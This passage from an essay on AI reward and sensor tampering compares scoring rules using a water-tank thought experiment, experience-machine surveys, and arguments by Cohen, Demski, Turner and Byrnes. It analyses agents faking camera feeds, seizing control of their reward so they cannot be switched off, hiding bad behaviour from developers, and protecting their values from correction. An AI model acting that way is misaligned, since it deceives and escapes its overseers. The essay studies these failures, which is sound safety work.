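| The camera is accurate at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent can undo the tampering | Yes, with WIPE | No | No |
| A later report could depend on the real water | Yes | No | No |

After GLUE or SIMULATE, a model that loses track of the water predicts the camera's reports just as well as one that remembers it. So the argument that a trained predictor will represent the water is strongest for a fake that an action-grounded value can also expose. To distinguish a permanent fake from the real outcome, the agent's model has to contain more than it needs to predict future reports.

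### What a predictive state leaves out

Once the glue sets, a full tank and an empty one behind the pictures have the same predictive state, so a utility function applied to a model containing only that state can't assign them different values. An agent that filled the tank and then used GLUE knew a moment earlier that the tank was full, but its current model no longer contains that information.

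In Baisero and Amato's corridor, which has ten hidden states, five predictions are enough to determine all the others. Compact models like this are attractive because they are efficient, but they are also the most likely to lose part of the reward. The reverse problem does not arise, because any reward that is a weighted sum of predictions from a finite hidden-state model can be rewritten exactly as a reward on that model's hidden states.

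The loss is easy to calculate for the tank. Without SIMULATE, there are six hidden states, and five predictions determine everything the camera could report. Baisero and Amato's formula for the closest approximation, which weights errors in all the states equally, gives these scores:

| Hidden state | Score the designer wants | Closest score that predictions allow |
|---|---|---|
| Full, clear lens | 1 | 1 |
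| Empty, clear lens | 0 | 0 |
| Full, taped picture | 1 | 1 |
| Empty, taped picture | 0 | 0 |
| Full, glued picture | 1 | 0.5 |
| Empty, glued picture | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent using the approximate score gets half the full score for gluing a picture in front of an empty tank (GLUE). If FILL worked only four times in ten, GLUE would give the agent a better score on the next step.

Whether a learned model keeps the missing distinction depends on whether the learner tries to shorten its program or save memory. Hibbard's agent looks for a short program. Once a program contains rules for how FILL and DRAIN move water, suspending those rules after GLUE takes extra code, so the shortest program probably keeps tracking the water that nobody can see. Peirce had a similar reason for calling the untested diamond hard, since denying it would complicate the laws that hold for other diamonds. A learner that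 tries to save memory has the opposite incentive, because it can drop the water variable after GLUE and predict equally well.

### The price of remembering

The designer could instead keep the predictive state and let the score also depend on the remembered history. Kosoy calls such scores *semi-instrumental*. Each history gets its own experiment, and the score is the experiment's average result when run from the present state. The experiment can be to stop at once and report 1 after the history "FILL, 'full', GLUE", and to stop at once and report 0 after GLUE alone from an empty tank. The two glued tanks then have different scores even though their futures are the same.

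This works only if the agent remembers its history. If somebody erased its memory after it used GLUE, it might never be able to estimate its score again. An action-grounded value does not have this weakness, because the agent can always run the experiment from its current state.

Kosoy also objects that such scores can make any policy optimal, which is easy to verify. For any deterministic policy, a history-dependent score can give the agent 1 at every step for as long as it has followed the policy, and 0 forever after it departs. Following the policy then earns the highest possible score in every environment. Everitt and colleagues used the same device to reward a single safe policy. A constant score also makes every policy optimal, but only because it favours none of them, whereas a history-dependent score can favour one policy, however foolish, and give the agent a lower score for any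 departure from it.

This is a serious objection to using such scores to explain what an agent is aiming at, but it is weaker against a designer who has a particular score in mind. "The probability that the tank is full, given the history and this model" depends on the history, but it can't be made to reward just any behaviour. The designer chooses only which variable to value, and the model fixes how much each action and report counts. Because the model limits what the score can reward, it matters a great deal whether the model is right.

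### When the model is wrong

Abram Demski divides the delusion-box problem into an easy version and a hard one, as he did with wireheading. The easy version has a solution like Hibbard's. If the agent's model represents the box as a box, plans to use it score badly. The hard version arises because nobody can give an agent a perfect model of the real world. An agent with an imperfect model might enter a "generalized" delusion box, a situation that its model wrongly counts as success.

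In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the design needs an accurate model but thinks inaccurate models will cause simpler failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

The comparison understates the danger, because an agent that compares many plans tends to pick one that its model overrates. Suppose it considers FILL, which scores 0.9, and 1,000 other plans that would all leave the tank empty. If the model wrongly gives 0.95 to 1 per cent of the useless plans, ten of them outrank FILL, and the agent picks one of those ten even though the model is right about the other 99 per cent. *The Pointers Problem* gives this effect, known as Goodhart's law, as the reason an approximate value function is almost never good enough.

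Hibbard's design makes this worse by using only the most probable model. Suppose the agent finds a hose it has never tried. In a model with probability 0.8, the hose is certain to fill the tank. In a rival model with probability 0.2, it only sprays the lens and jams the camera on "full". An agent that uses only the leading model gives the hose a score of 1 and prefers it to FILL. An agent that averages over both models gives it 0.8 and chooses FILL. The second agent may also have a reason to test the hose, while the first has none because it treats the leading model as certain. However, averaging requires the designers' description of the goal to pick out the water in every model.

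An agent could also improve its model as it learns. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard points out that such an agent may conclude that it should block updates to its own utility function. The function is an approximation computed from an approximate model, so it should change as the model improves, but the agent judges its plans by the current version.

Hibbard's first answer is to build two agents. The first takes no actions in the world and only learns a model, using the interactions of simple assistants that each deal with one person. The second acts, and receives a utility function based on the finished model. The designers can delay starting the second agent until they think the model is accurate enough. That should reduce ordinary errors, but a model learned from assistants and their users may contain little information about situations that only a much more capable agent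 could create, including new ways of tampering.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent plan as if its model will never change. This would remove its motive to block updates, but the agent still would not know which updates it needs. An agent can be cautious about the hose because one of its models describes a jammed camera. If a fake outcome counts as real under every model the agent considers, averaging over them gives the fake the full value of the real outcome.

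## Values about facts no experiment could reveal

A hidden-state value seems to protect better against tampering than an action-grounded value because only the hidden-state value can rank a full tank above SIMULATE. Critics of hidden-state values doubt that an agent can usefully pursue a difference that no experiment would reveal.

### Caring about what one will never see

People often want things they will never be able to check. They write wills, buy life insurance and hope that strangers they will never hear of are happy. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. A friend may want the missing person to be living happily somewhere. The friend may never find out whether this is true, and merely believing it would not fulfil the wish.

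Wentworth argues that human values depend on *latent variables*, the parts of a person's model of the world that the person doesn't sense directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are latent variables. People infer a friend's happiness from a smile, but they care about the happiness, and a fake smile can look the same.

Such a value can guide decisions even if nobody could calculate it, because an agent only has to work out what its choices would change. Suppose Alice values the total happiness of everyone alive, $U = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N$. She could never add this up. But if her donation affects only the seventh person, changing $x_7$ to $x_7'$, then

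$$U' - U = x_7' - x_7$$

The terms for everyone else cancel, including people she has never thought about.

An AI that learned people's values from their reactions could easily get those values wrong. Wentworth imagines one that asks a person to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. The person gives a low rank to a world where the news shows mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

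Hidden-state values are also hard to specify, because they depend on a person's model of the world. A person might want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would fulfil that wish. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to find what, if anything, a latent variable in such a model corresponds to in the world. An AI that relies on the person's model inherits its mistakes, but a more accurate model may not contain the things the person cares about. Abram Demski replied that people often have to revise their concepts when something they valued turns out not to exist, and that an AI should learn how they would want to revise them.

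### Who could run the test

Many of Wentworth's examples do not require a hidden-state value. For example, Alice will probably never meet the person her donation saves, but she could travel to where that person lives and look, so an action-grounded value is enough.

There are other facts that Alice can't discover. Suppose a stranger a day's journey away has a headache for an hour, tells nobody and forgets it, and the headache leaves no trace. No experiment that Alice could start now would detect the headache, so it can't affect a value based on the results of her actions, even though someone in the room next to the stranger could have found out about it by asking.

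| Fact | Could this agent still test it? | Could anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tank is full after COVER | Yes, with WIPE | Yes |
| Whether a distant stranger has a brief headache | No | Yes, at the time |
| Whether the tank is full after SIMULATE | No | Yes, with a dipstick |
| What happens after the agent's destruction | No | Yes |
| A difference that never affects any observation | No | No |

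The objections to hidden-state values are strongest when those values concern differences that nobody could ever detect. Sensor tampering usually hides a fact from one agent, but everyone else can still check it.

### The experience machine

We can't learn from a person's choices how much they value things those choices can't affect. Philosophers therefore ask about imaginary choices. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and took this as evidence that they care about more than how their lives feel.

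In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter compare this debate to the choice between an agent that maximises reward, which would enter the machine, and one with a utility function over states of the world, which would not. An agent with an action-grounded value would not object to a machine that never broke down and responded convincingly to everything its user might do. If the machine only played back a script, though, a user could expose it by trying something unscripted.

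Later surveys tested whether people would refuse, and why. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, some learned nothing about their real lives, while others learned that they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail or multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

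*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) had students advise a stranger called Boris. Boris had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had most of his enjoyable experiences, and half in reality. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) presented a further survey, which asked people in the United States about a machine that serves one person. Some of them also read that all their family and friends had entered machines of their own.

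| Survey | People | Situation | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | 79 | Nozick's machine | 84% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Already in a machine; real life not described | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Already in a machine; really in prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Already in a machine; really rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | About 80 | Advice to Boris; machine more enjoyable | 45% |
| Rowland | 81 | Advice to Boris; both lives equally happy | 90% |
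| Weijers | 140 | Machine for one person | 58% |
| Weijers | 101 | Machine for one person; family and friends in their own | 32% |

De Brigard attributes the usual reaction to Nozick's machine to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, and still argues along these lines in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). But for people who imagine they are already in a machine, the same bias favours staying there, so these versions skew answers in the opposite direction. The groups were also so small that the difference between 54 and 50 per cent of 24 people is one student.

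Weijers's surveys allow a rough estimate of the size of the bias. The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the version about Boris than in Nozick's. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant factors from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to removing the status quo. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their own present lives, so status quo bias could account for 12 to 24 of the 40 points.

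In a 2011 run, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) chose the machine for a Boris who had lived both in it and in reality, compared with 45 of 93 (48 per cent) for a Boris who was only offered entry. Even this 12-point gap is uncertain, because chance alone would produce one at least as large in the same direction about one time in twenty.

Someone who chooses the experience machine may still value reality, as Rowland points out, but think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland asked people to choose between two equally happy lives, 73 of 81 chose the one in reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good. This probably made little difference, since only one of the 73 wrote that they would have chosen that answer.

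Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe a more serious objection, the "freebie problem", in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. If choosing reality requires no sacrifice, anyone who thinks it *might* be worth something has a reason to choose it. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that people give reality some weight, but little evidence of how much.

An agent's choice between filling the tank and faking it can depend on how much it values facts no experiment could reveal. Suppose the agent gives weight $w$ to the real water and $1-w$ to what experiments would show. FILL scores 0.9 on both, so its overall score is 0.9. SIMULATE scores 0 on the real water and 1 on the experiments, so its overall score is $1-w$. The agent prefers FILL only if $w$ is greater than 0.1, so a very small weight on the real water would not prevent tampering.

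The survey about family and friends suggests that much of what people value about reality is other people. The machine offered convincing versions of the same people in both cases, so those who stayed out of the machine because of their families apparently wanted the real people, not only the experience of being with them. Some, however, may have been thinking of their families' welfare despite instructions to ignore it.

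### A reward that nobody could learn

Even if people have hidden-state values, an agent may be unable to learn how to satisfy them. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* illustrates this with an agent that has two actions and gets the same observation whichever it takes. On one hypothesis, the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and on the other hypothesis the rewards are swapped. However often the agent tries both actions, it can't learn which hypothesis is true.

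Suppose it considers the hypotheses equally likely and takes the first action with probability $p$. Its expected reward in each round is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An agent that knew the right hypothesis would earn 1 per round, so the expected loss under every policy is one half per round, or 50 over 100 rounds. If one round of testing could reveal the right hypothesis, the agent would lose at most 1 in total.

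Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's expectation of it removes this loss from the calculation, but not in reality. Both actions are then worth one half, so the ideal agent used for comparison can't do better. That agent knows which hypothesis is true but has to calculate its reward as if it didn't.

Kosoy compares such a goal to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster (a parody of a god) when the world would behave the same without it. This is a good objection to goals about facts that never affect anything observable. It is weaker against a goal about the tank, because an agent can learn a lot about water before it tampers with its camera.

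SIMULATE presents a smaller version of the problem. The program might only replace the camera feed, or it might also fill the tank, and both hypotheses predict the same reports forever. An agent that cared about real water and thought the hypotheses equally likely would give SIMULATE an expected score of 0.5, so it would choose FILL and expect 0.9. If it knew the truth, it would choose SIMULATE when the program also fills the tank and FILL otherwise, for an average of 0.95. Its loss from not knowing is 0.05, a tenth of the loss in Kosoy's example.

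The loss is even smaller if the agent doubts that a video program can pump water. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to the program also filling the tank, the expected loss is 0.001. The agent could base this doubt on what it has seen pumps and programs do elsewhere, much as Peirce relied on other diamonds to call an untested one hard.

### Could a perfect fake be a real tank?

Someone defending action-grounded values might deny that a perfect fake is a fake. The philosopher David Chalmers gives an argument for this in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003). He considers a brain in a vat whose inputs have always come from a computer simulation of a world, and argues that most of the brain's beliefs about its surroundings are true, contrary to the usual view that nearly all of them are false.

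The argument breaks the brain's situation into three claims:

- Physical processes consist of computation at a deeper level.
- Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.
- Minds are outside that world too, but interact with it.

None of these claims implies that there are no tables. If the first is true, tables are made of something surprising. Chalmers then argues that living in a lifelong simulation amounts to all three claims being true, and to the creators having designed the computation as a simulation. The tables in the simulation are therefore real tables made of bits.

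In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, Chalmers bases this partly on *structuralism*, the view that physical theories describe only the structure of the world. On this view, photons are whatever plays the role that physics gives to photons. If a program responded to every action as a full tank would, it might then contain a tank of another kind.

Christopher Peacocke objects that something can play another thing's role without being that thing. In Peacocke's example, sounds in a two-dimensional world affect one another only if they are close in pitch, so pitch acts like a third dimension of space without being one. Chalmers answers that if pitch also caused people's experiences of location, they would conclude that the third dimension of their world was made of pitch. Chalmers finds the matter less clear if pitch plays only part of the role.

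SIMULATE plays only a small part of a water tank's role. Chalmers imagines a simulation that can track every particle, but this program needs only a single stored bit for FILL and DRAIN to change. That is enough for one agent with one camera, though the bit cannot put out a fire or wet a visitor's dipstick. The physical tank is also still there, and it is empty, whereas a brain that has spent its whole life in a simulation has never dealt with any other tables that its word "table" could refer to.

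Chalmers argues only that a brain that was never outside the vat has mostly true beliefs. The agent, by contrast, dealt with the physical tank before it ran the program, and its designers had that tank in mind when they wrote the goal. Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* quotes a different scenario, in which simulators move Chalmers into a temporary copy of the world "to fool me". Someone moved this way who believes they are still in their own kitchen is wrong, however good the copy is.

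So the argument may well succeed for a simulation that has always contained everyone. But it gives little support to treating SIMULATE as success, because that simulation starts partway through the agent's life and covers only the agent's camera.

### The robot that dies for its goal

An agent also can't run experiments after it is destroyed. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by blocking an assassin's bullets with its body. Doing so may be the best way to achieve its goal, but afterwards the robot can't check whether the client survived. Kosoy's definitions don't cover this case, because they assume that the agent keeps acting and observing forever.

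One repair is to add a special observation that the robot always receives after death and never before. All deaths then have the same predictive state, so they must all have the same score, $c$. Suppose a surviving robot scores 1 if its client is alive and 0 if the client is dead. The robot will block the bullets to save a client who would otherwise die only if $c$ is greater than 0. But then it will also sacrifice itself when the client is certain to die anyway, because $c$ is still better than 0. No choice of $c$ makes the robot sacrifice itself when this would save the client but not when the client would die anyway.

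Kosoy also considers treating the dead robot as a "ghost", which keeps receiving observations of the world but can no longer affect it. An agent that watches a room through a camera might predict its own future this way, because the simplest continuation of the video is more video of the same room. The robot could then distinguish a death that saves its client from one that doesn't. Kosoy thinks this approach is very fragile, because it depends on how the agent happens to extend a series of observations that will stop.

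A more direct solution drops the requirement that the agent can learn what its outcomes are worth. The designer can then define many states in which the agent is dead, all producing the same observation but carrying different rewards. This amounts to assigning value to hidden states for everything after death. It makes sacrifice easy to represent, but Kosoy loses any guarantee about how well the agent will learn.

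Kosoy's last proposal tries to recover a learning guarantee using an outside advisor who knows which irreversible actions to avoid. Rewards after death can depend on anything, while rewards before death still depend only on the predictive state. Kosoy thinks such a guarantee is plausible but leaves the proof to future work. The agent would also help shut itself down if the advisor favoured shutdown.

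This proposal does not directly apply to SIMULATE. It relies on the agent's actions having no effect after death, which distinguishes dead states from living ones. After SIMULATE, the agent continues to act and receives a suitable report after each action, so nothing it observes could show that it had entered a state where a different scoring rule should apply.

### Letting someone else run the test

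After the robot is destroyed, a doctor could still check its client for a pulse. Following Peirce's idea that anyone can run the relevant experiments, a designer could define the robot's goal by what the doctor would find, and the goal for the tank by what a visitor's dipstick would show. These are hidden-state values relative to the agent's own experiments, because the agent may never observe anything that depends on the result. But they exclude differences that nobody could detect, so Kosoy's objection fits them less well than it fits goals that depend on such differences.

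The agent can also learn from them in advance. While its camera works, it can compare visitors' dipstick readings with its own reports. Someone could run the SIMULATE program on the camera of a second tank while the agent watched that tank through a different camera. The agent would then find out whether the program fills tanks or only replaces the video, which it could never discover by running the program on its only camera.

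The agent could still tamper with these tests, for example by marking the dipstick with a false waterline or intercepting the visitor's report. Intercepting the report is enough if the goal depends on that report. But if the goal depends on what any competent investigator would find, the agent has to deceive every possible investigator, which is much harder than taking over one camera.

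## Whether training can make an agent value the outcome and not its sign

A designer who wants an agent to care about what a visitor's dipstick would show still has to give the agent that goal. An agent that learns its goal from feedback has to infer what people meant to reward. During ordinary training, the tank is full whenever the camera reports "full", so a reward for one is also a reward for the other. The agent may know exactly how COVER would make the two differ and still have no evidence of which one people meant to reward.

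### A box that shows how well the world is going

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would probably come to value the sign. The argument starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always a correct measure of how good the world is, which removes the problem of judging success. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Cohen explains the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

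At least two hypotheses explain all the rewards the agent has received so far:

- In the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box.
- In the *proximal* model, reward equals the number the camera sees, which is a step closer to the agent's own computation.

An agent will try to improve the world if it believes the distal model, but will try to control what the camera sees if it believes the proximal one. Both models make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so ordinary experience can't favour either one.

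The agent could tell the distal and proximal models apart by holding a card in front of the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the card has a 1 written on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward comes from the camera, so it drops the distal model.

The agent is right about where its reward comes from. It has learned nothing new about what its designers wanted, but its reward is its only evidence about that. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that "no observation can refute that". Every reward arrives as a reading, so an experiment can refute the hypothesis that reward depends on the world but not the hypothesis that it depends on the reading.

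An agent with an action-grounded value has a fixed scoring rule, so when it wipes the lens, it learns about the tank. An agent that is still learning its scoring rule from the camera's reports also becomes better informed by experimenting, but it acquires the wrong goal, because it learns from COVER that an empty tank can earn full reward.

### When the agent would run the test

Cohen lists six assumptions behind the conclusion and describes cases in which they would fail.

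| Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow task that a fixed routine can do well |
| It plans rationally, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost | A pessimistic agent that Cohen designed |
| It doesn't start out thinking the distal model far more plausible | An agent that only plays chess |
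| Testing costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until its task ends |
| It can beat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible | An agent no more capable than the people guarding the camera |

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test and adopt the proximal model, and the last two lead it to take control. Cohen expects people to switch off an agent that they catch with a card over its camera, so the agent would first have to make sure that nobody could switch it off. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already described this incentive for an agent to gain power to intervene in its own reward.

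The chess player is an exception because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler idea than "I am on a planet where a computer decides whether I have won, and I could interfere with it". The player also can barely test the second idea by making chess moves. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs little extra detail to represent the proximal model.

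A short calculation shows how the assumptions about planning, plausibility and cost interact. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step. The agent gives the proximal model probability $p$, and if that model is right, tampering earns 1 per step. If the distal model is right, the attempt wastes one step and loses 0.9. An agent that cares equally about its next $T$ rewards gains by testing if

$$0.1\,p\,T > 0.9\,(1-p)$$

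If the agent finds the two models equally plausible, it tests whenever $T$ is more than 9. If an agent cares about only five rewards, it tests only if $p$ is above about 0.64.

If the agent thinks simpler hypotheses more probable, and the proximal model takes 30 more bits to describe, the odds against that model are about a billion to one. At one reward per second, the agent would have to care about the next 306 years to find the test worthwhile. But a clever agent may think of a test that risks a loss of only 0.001, and then caring about the next 124 days is enough. A strong initial bias towards the right hypothesis can therefore protect the camera, but the protection weakens as the agent gets better at designing experiments.

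An interviewer suggests training the agent with a sheet of paper in front of the camera and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagines a button that people press to mark such rewards as wrong. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which also fits the new evidence. This revised model is slightly more complicated, and Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether enough such changes could make an agent ignore the proximal model.

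Cohen's pessimistic agent avoids the test in a different way. It considers every reasonably plausible model and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of them predicts. If the distal model is one of these, the worst result of the test is a wasted step, so the agent never runs it. When all its options look bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead. Pessimism may stop the agent from tampering with the camera, but it doesn't make the agent care more about the world.

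Replacing rewards with demonstrations doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an agent watches what people do and infers what they were trying to achieve. It may conclude that they acted for their own benefit, but it could also conclude that they acted to put recordings of human behaviour into its computer, since their actions reliably had that effect. Cohen thinks an agent might find the second explanation less plausible from the start, but otherwise sees the same problem as with rewards.

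### "A bridge" and "what people labelled a bridge"

Labels are similarly ambiguous, even for an agent that judges its model of the world instead of its camera images. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes an agent that judges only images, which it learned to classify from labelled examples, and that plays itself a video of a bridge. Its trainers can include videos among the negative examples, but they would have to anticipate every trick, while the rest of the agent keeps learning new ones.

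Demski then considers a system that first learns a model of the world just by predicting, and separately learns which states of that model count as building a bridge. This resembles a belief-based reward. Even if the system has never seen a particular trick, it may well reject it for the right reason, which is that the model contains no bridge.

But people had to label the examples. The intended hypothesis, "a bridge is being built", competes with "this is one of the situations that people recorded for this system and labelled as bridge-building". The second hypothesis matches every label by definition, so the first can never fit better. More negative examples don't help, because an example that counted against the second hypothesis would need to be labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

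If the people make mistakes, the wrong hypothesis fits their labels better than the right one. Suppose they label 1,000 tanks, and taped pictures fool them 10 times. "The tank is full" matches 990 labels, while "people labelled the tank full" matches all 1,000. If the learner treats the mismatches as random errors at a rate of 1 per cent, it needs about 81 bits to record which labels were wrong. It will therefore select the hypothesis about labels unless describing that hypothesis takes at least 81 bits more. This assumes that the learner's model can predict the mistakes, which it could do if it represents the pictures.

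An observation-utility agent would not solve this problem. It protects whatever utility function it has, including one that training got wrong.

Demski proposes that people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. One way to do this is to ask them about made-up cases, such as a bridge in a world with nobody to evaluate bridges. People would still call it a bridge, but the hypothesis about recorded labels implies that it isn't one.

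But the answers to these questions are also labels, and the hypothesis "whatever the people being asked will answer" fits all of them. The system can exclude that hypothesis only if people see it and reject it, and the system gives their rejection more weight than the hypothesis's perfect fit. Demski acknowledges that the system would have to explain its learned models in terms people can understand, which is a hard problem of its own.

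### Values that form before the shortcut

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) doubts that training usually produces agents that want reward. Turner treats reward as something that changes an agent rather than something the agent tries to get. Reward makes some actions more likely in similar situations, and so strengthens the kind of thinking that leads to them.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. This strengthens the robot's habits of noticing trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Its training hasn't made it want the button pressed. It can also predict that pressing the button would strengthen its habit of doing so and make it worse at collecting trash. If it cares about collecting trash, it has a reason not to press the button.

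Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot trains in a blue room, training supports caring about blue walls as much as caring about reward. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward.

Turner's argument is a good answer to the claim that agents must end up wanting reward, but it is less reassuring about sensors. The report "full" accompanies reward as reliably as the water does, so the argument gives no reason to expect an agent to value the water rather than the report. In Turner's own example, one of the robot's habits starts when a trash detector responds near the centre of its view, and a picture of trash might cause the same response.

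Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the argument to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without teaching it to predict its environment. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward but doubts that any real trained system will resemble it. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

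Demski agrees that it isn't true by definition that agents seek reward, but thinks the problem remains. An accurate model of whatever process produces the rewards will always predict them at least as well as any other model. So no reward can count against an agent that has adopted that process as its goal.

Turner replied that the timing of rewards matters as well as their content. If an agent comes to care about diamonds before it knows anything about its training, that value may already explain its rewards so well that later training corrects almost nothing. Demski tentatively disagreed, suspecting that a large neural network contains all the hypotheses from the start, so the order of the evidence makes little difference. Turner thought this went too far, since an agent that cared about diamonds could discover how its training worked and switch off its own learning. Demski accepted that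 locking in some values early might be possible, but could not think of powerful methods for doing it.

The order of training could affect whether an agent values the outcome or its sign, as a very simple learner shows. The learner always knows whether the tank is full and what the camera reports, and it predicts reward by adding a weight for water and a weight for the report. After each reward, it corrects its error by adjusting the weight of each one that was present by the same amount. If it first learns about water alone, the water weight reaches 1, so there is no error to correct when the report is added, and the report weight stays at 0. If it learns about both together, each weight ends up at 0.5.

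Now suppose the learner tries COVER on an empty tank, then wipes the lens and fills the tank. COVER earns 1 without any water, so only the report weight rises. Filling the tank then earns less than the learner predicts, so both weights fall. The table shows what happens when a learner that knew about water first repeats this sequence.

| Times it has tried COVER | Weight on water | Weight on report | Predicted reward for FILL | Predicted reward for COVER |
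|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.9 | 0.9375 |

After four tries, the learner prefers COVER. A learner that weighted both equally from the start begins at the second row, so it needs only three tries. Early training on water makes COVER unattractive, so the learner has no reason to try it, but that training gives little protection once somebody makes the learner try COVER or the learner tries it by accident. A neural network is much more complicated, but the example supports Turner's advice to keep the button away from an agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

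In the podcast, Cohen gives a reason to expect capable agents to keep paying attention to some signal of success. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another can only learn what counts as winning in each by treating something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. That evidence reaches the agent through a physical channel, which it could tamper with. In Cohen's view, "the agent just wants to win at chess" and "the agent is convinced that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent, and the important question is how strongly training has biased it towards that belief.

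Turner and Cohen also disagree about evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making most of them care about that above all. Turner takes this to show that selecting for something needn't produce agents that want it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only through real lives. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate such situations before they arise. This makes evolution a poor guide to training with a learned model, though it may still be a fair comparison for the methods in Turner's 2023 note.

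### Rewards measured in the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They object to human *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its effects, because the agent then can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant's reward could combine its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and an agent working on global warming could use measurements of carbon dioxide. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake was tasty after eating it, instead of rating the recipe beforehand.

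These rewards are grounded in a different sense from an action-grounded value, because they depend on what a measurement showed after the agent acted, not on what various experiments would show. By this standard, the camera's report is a grounded reward for filling the tank, and an agent that chooses COVER receives the full reward. An expert who judged the plan beforehand would reject COVER. Prejudgement may limit what an agent can discover, but in this case it also prevents tampering. *MONA* (2025) takes this approach by training agents on approval given in advance, including in a small grid where the agent can get more reward by blocking a camera.

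Silver and Sutton recognise that a single measurement is not enough to make an agent do what its user wants. They suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. The user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the combination over time. The agent optimises the combined measurements, while this slower process optimises the user's satisfaction and corrects any mismatch between the two.

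Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that this plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise, which would produce real steps but not a good outcome. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback.

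Byrnes thinks adding the slower process doesn't help. Suppose the process can choose any weighting of 100 measurements. If every weighting would lead a capable agent to do something terrible, the process is only choosing a spot in a "100-dimensional snake pit".

Whether every weighting is that bad depends on how easily the agent can fake the measurements. Suppose honest work scores 0.9 out of 1, and tampering scores 1 minus 0.02 for each measurement faked. If the agent has to fake six, tampering scores 0.88, so honest work is better. Combining measurements may therefore work well for agents of limited ability. Byrnes accepts that developers can currently watch for bad behaviour, change the reward and try again, but expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and hide what it is doing.

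Byrnes also points out that an agent's learned values can differ from its reward function, since it has to evaluate a plan before any reward arrives. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, which in effect changes their reward function to match their values. This supports Turner's claim that an agent may resist a shortcut it has never tried. But an agent that protects its values from later rewards will do so even when those values are wrong, and its designers can't then correct it by changing the reward.

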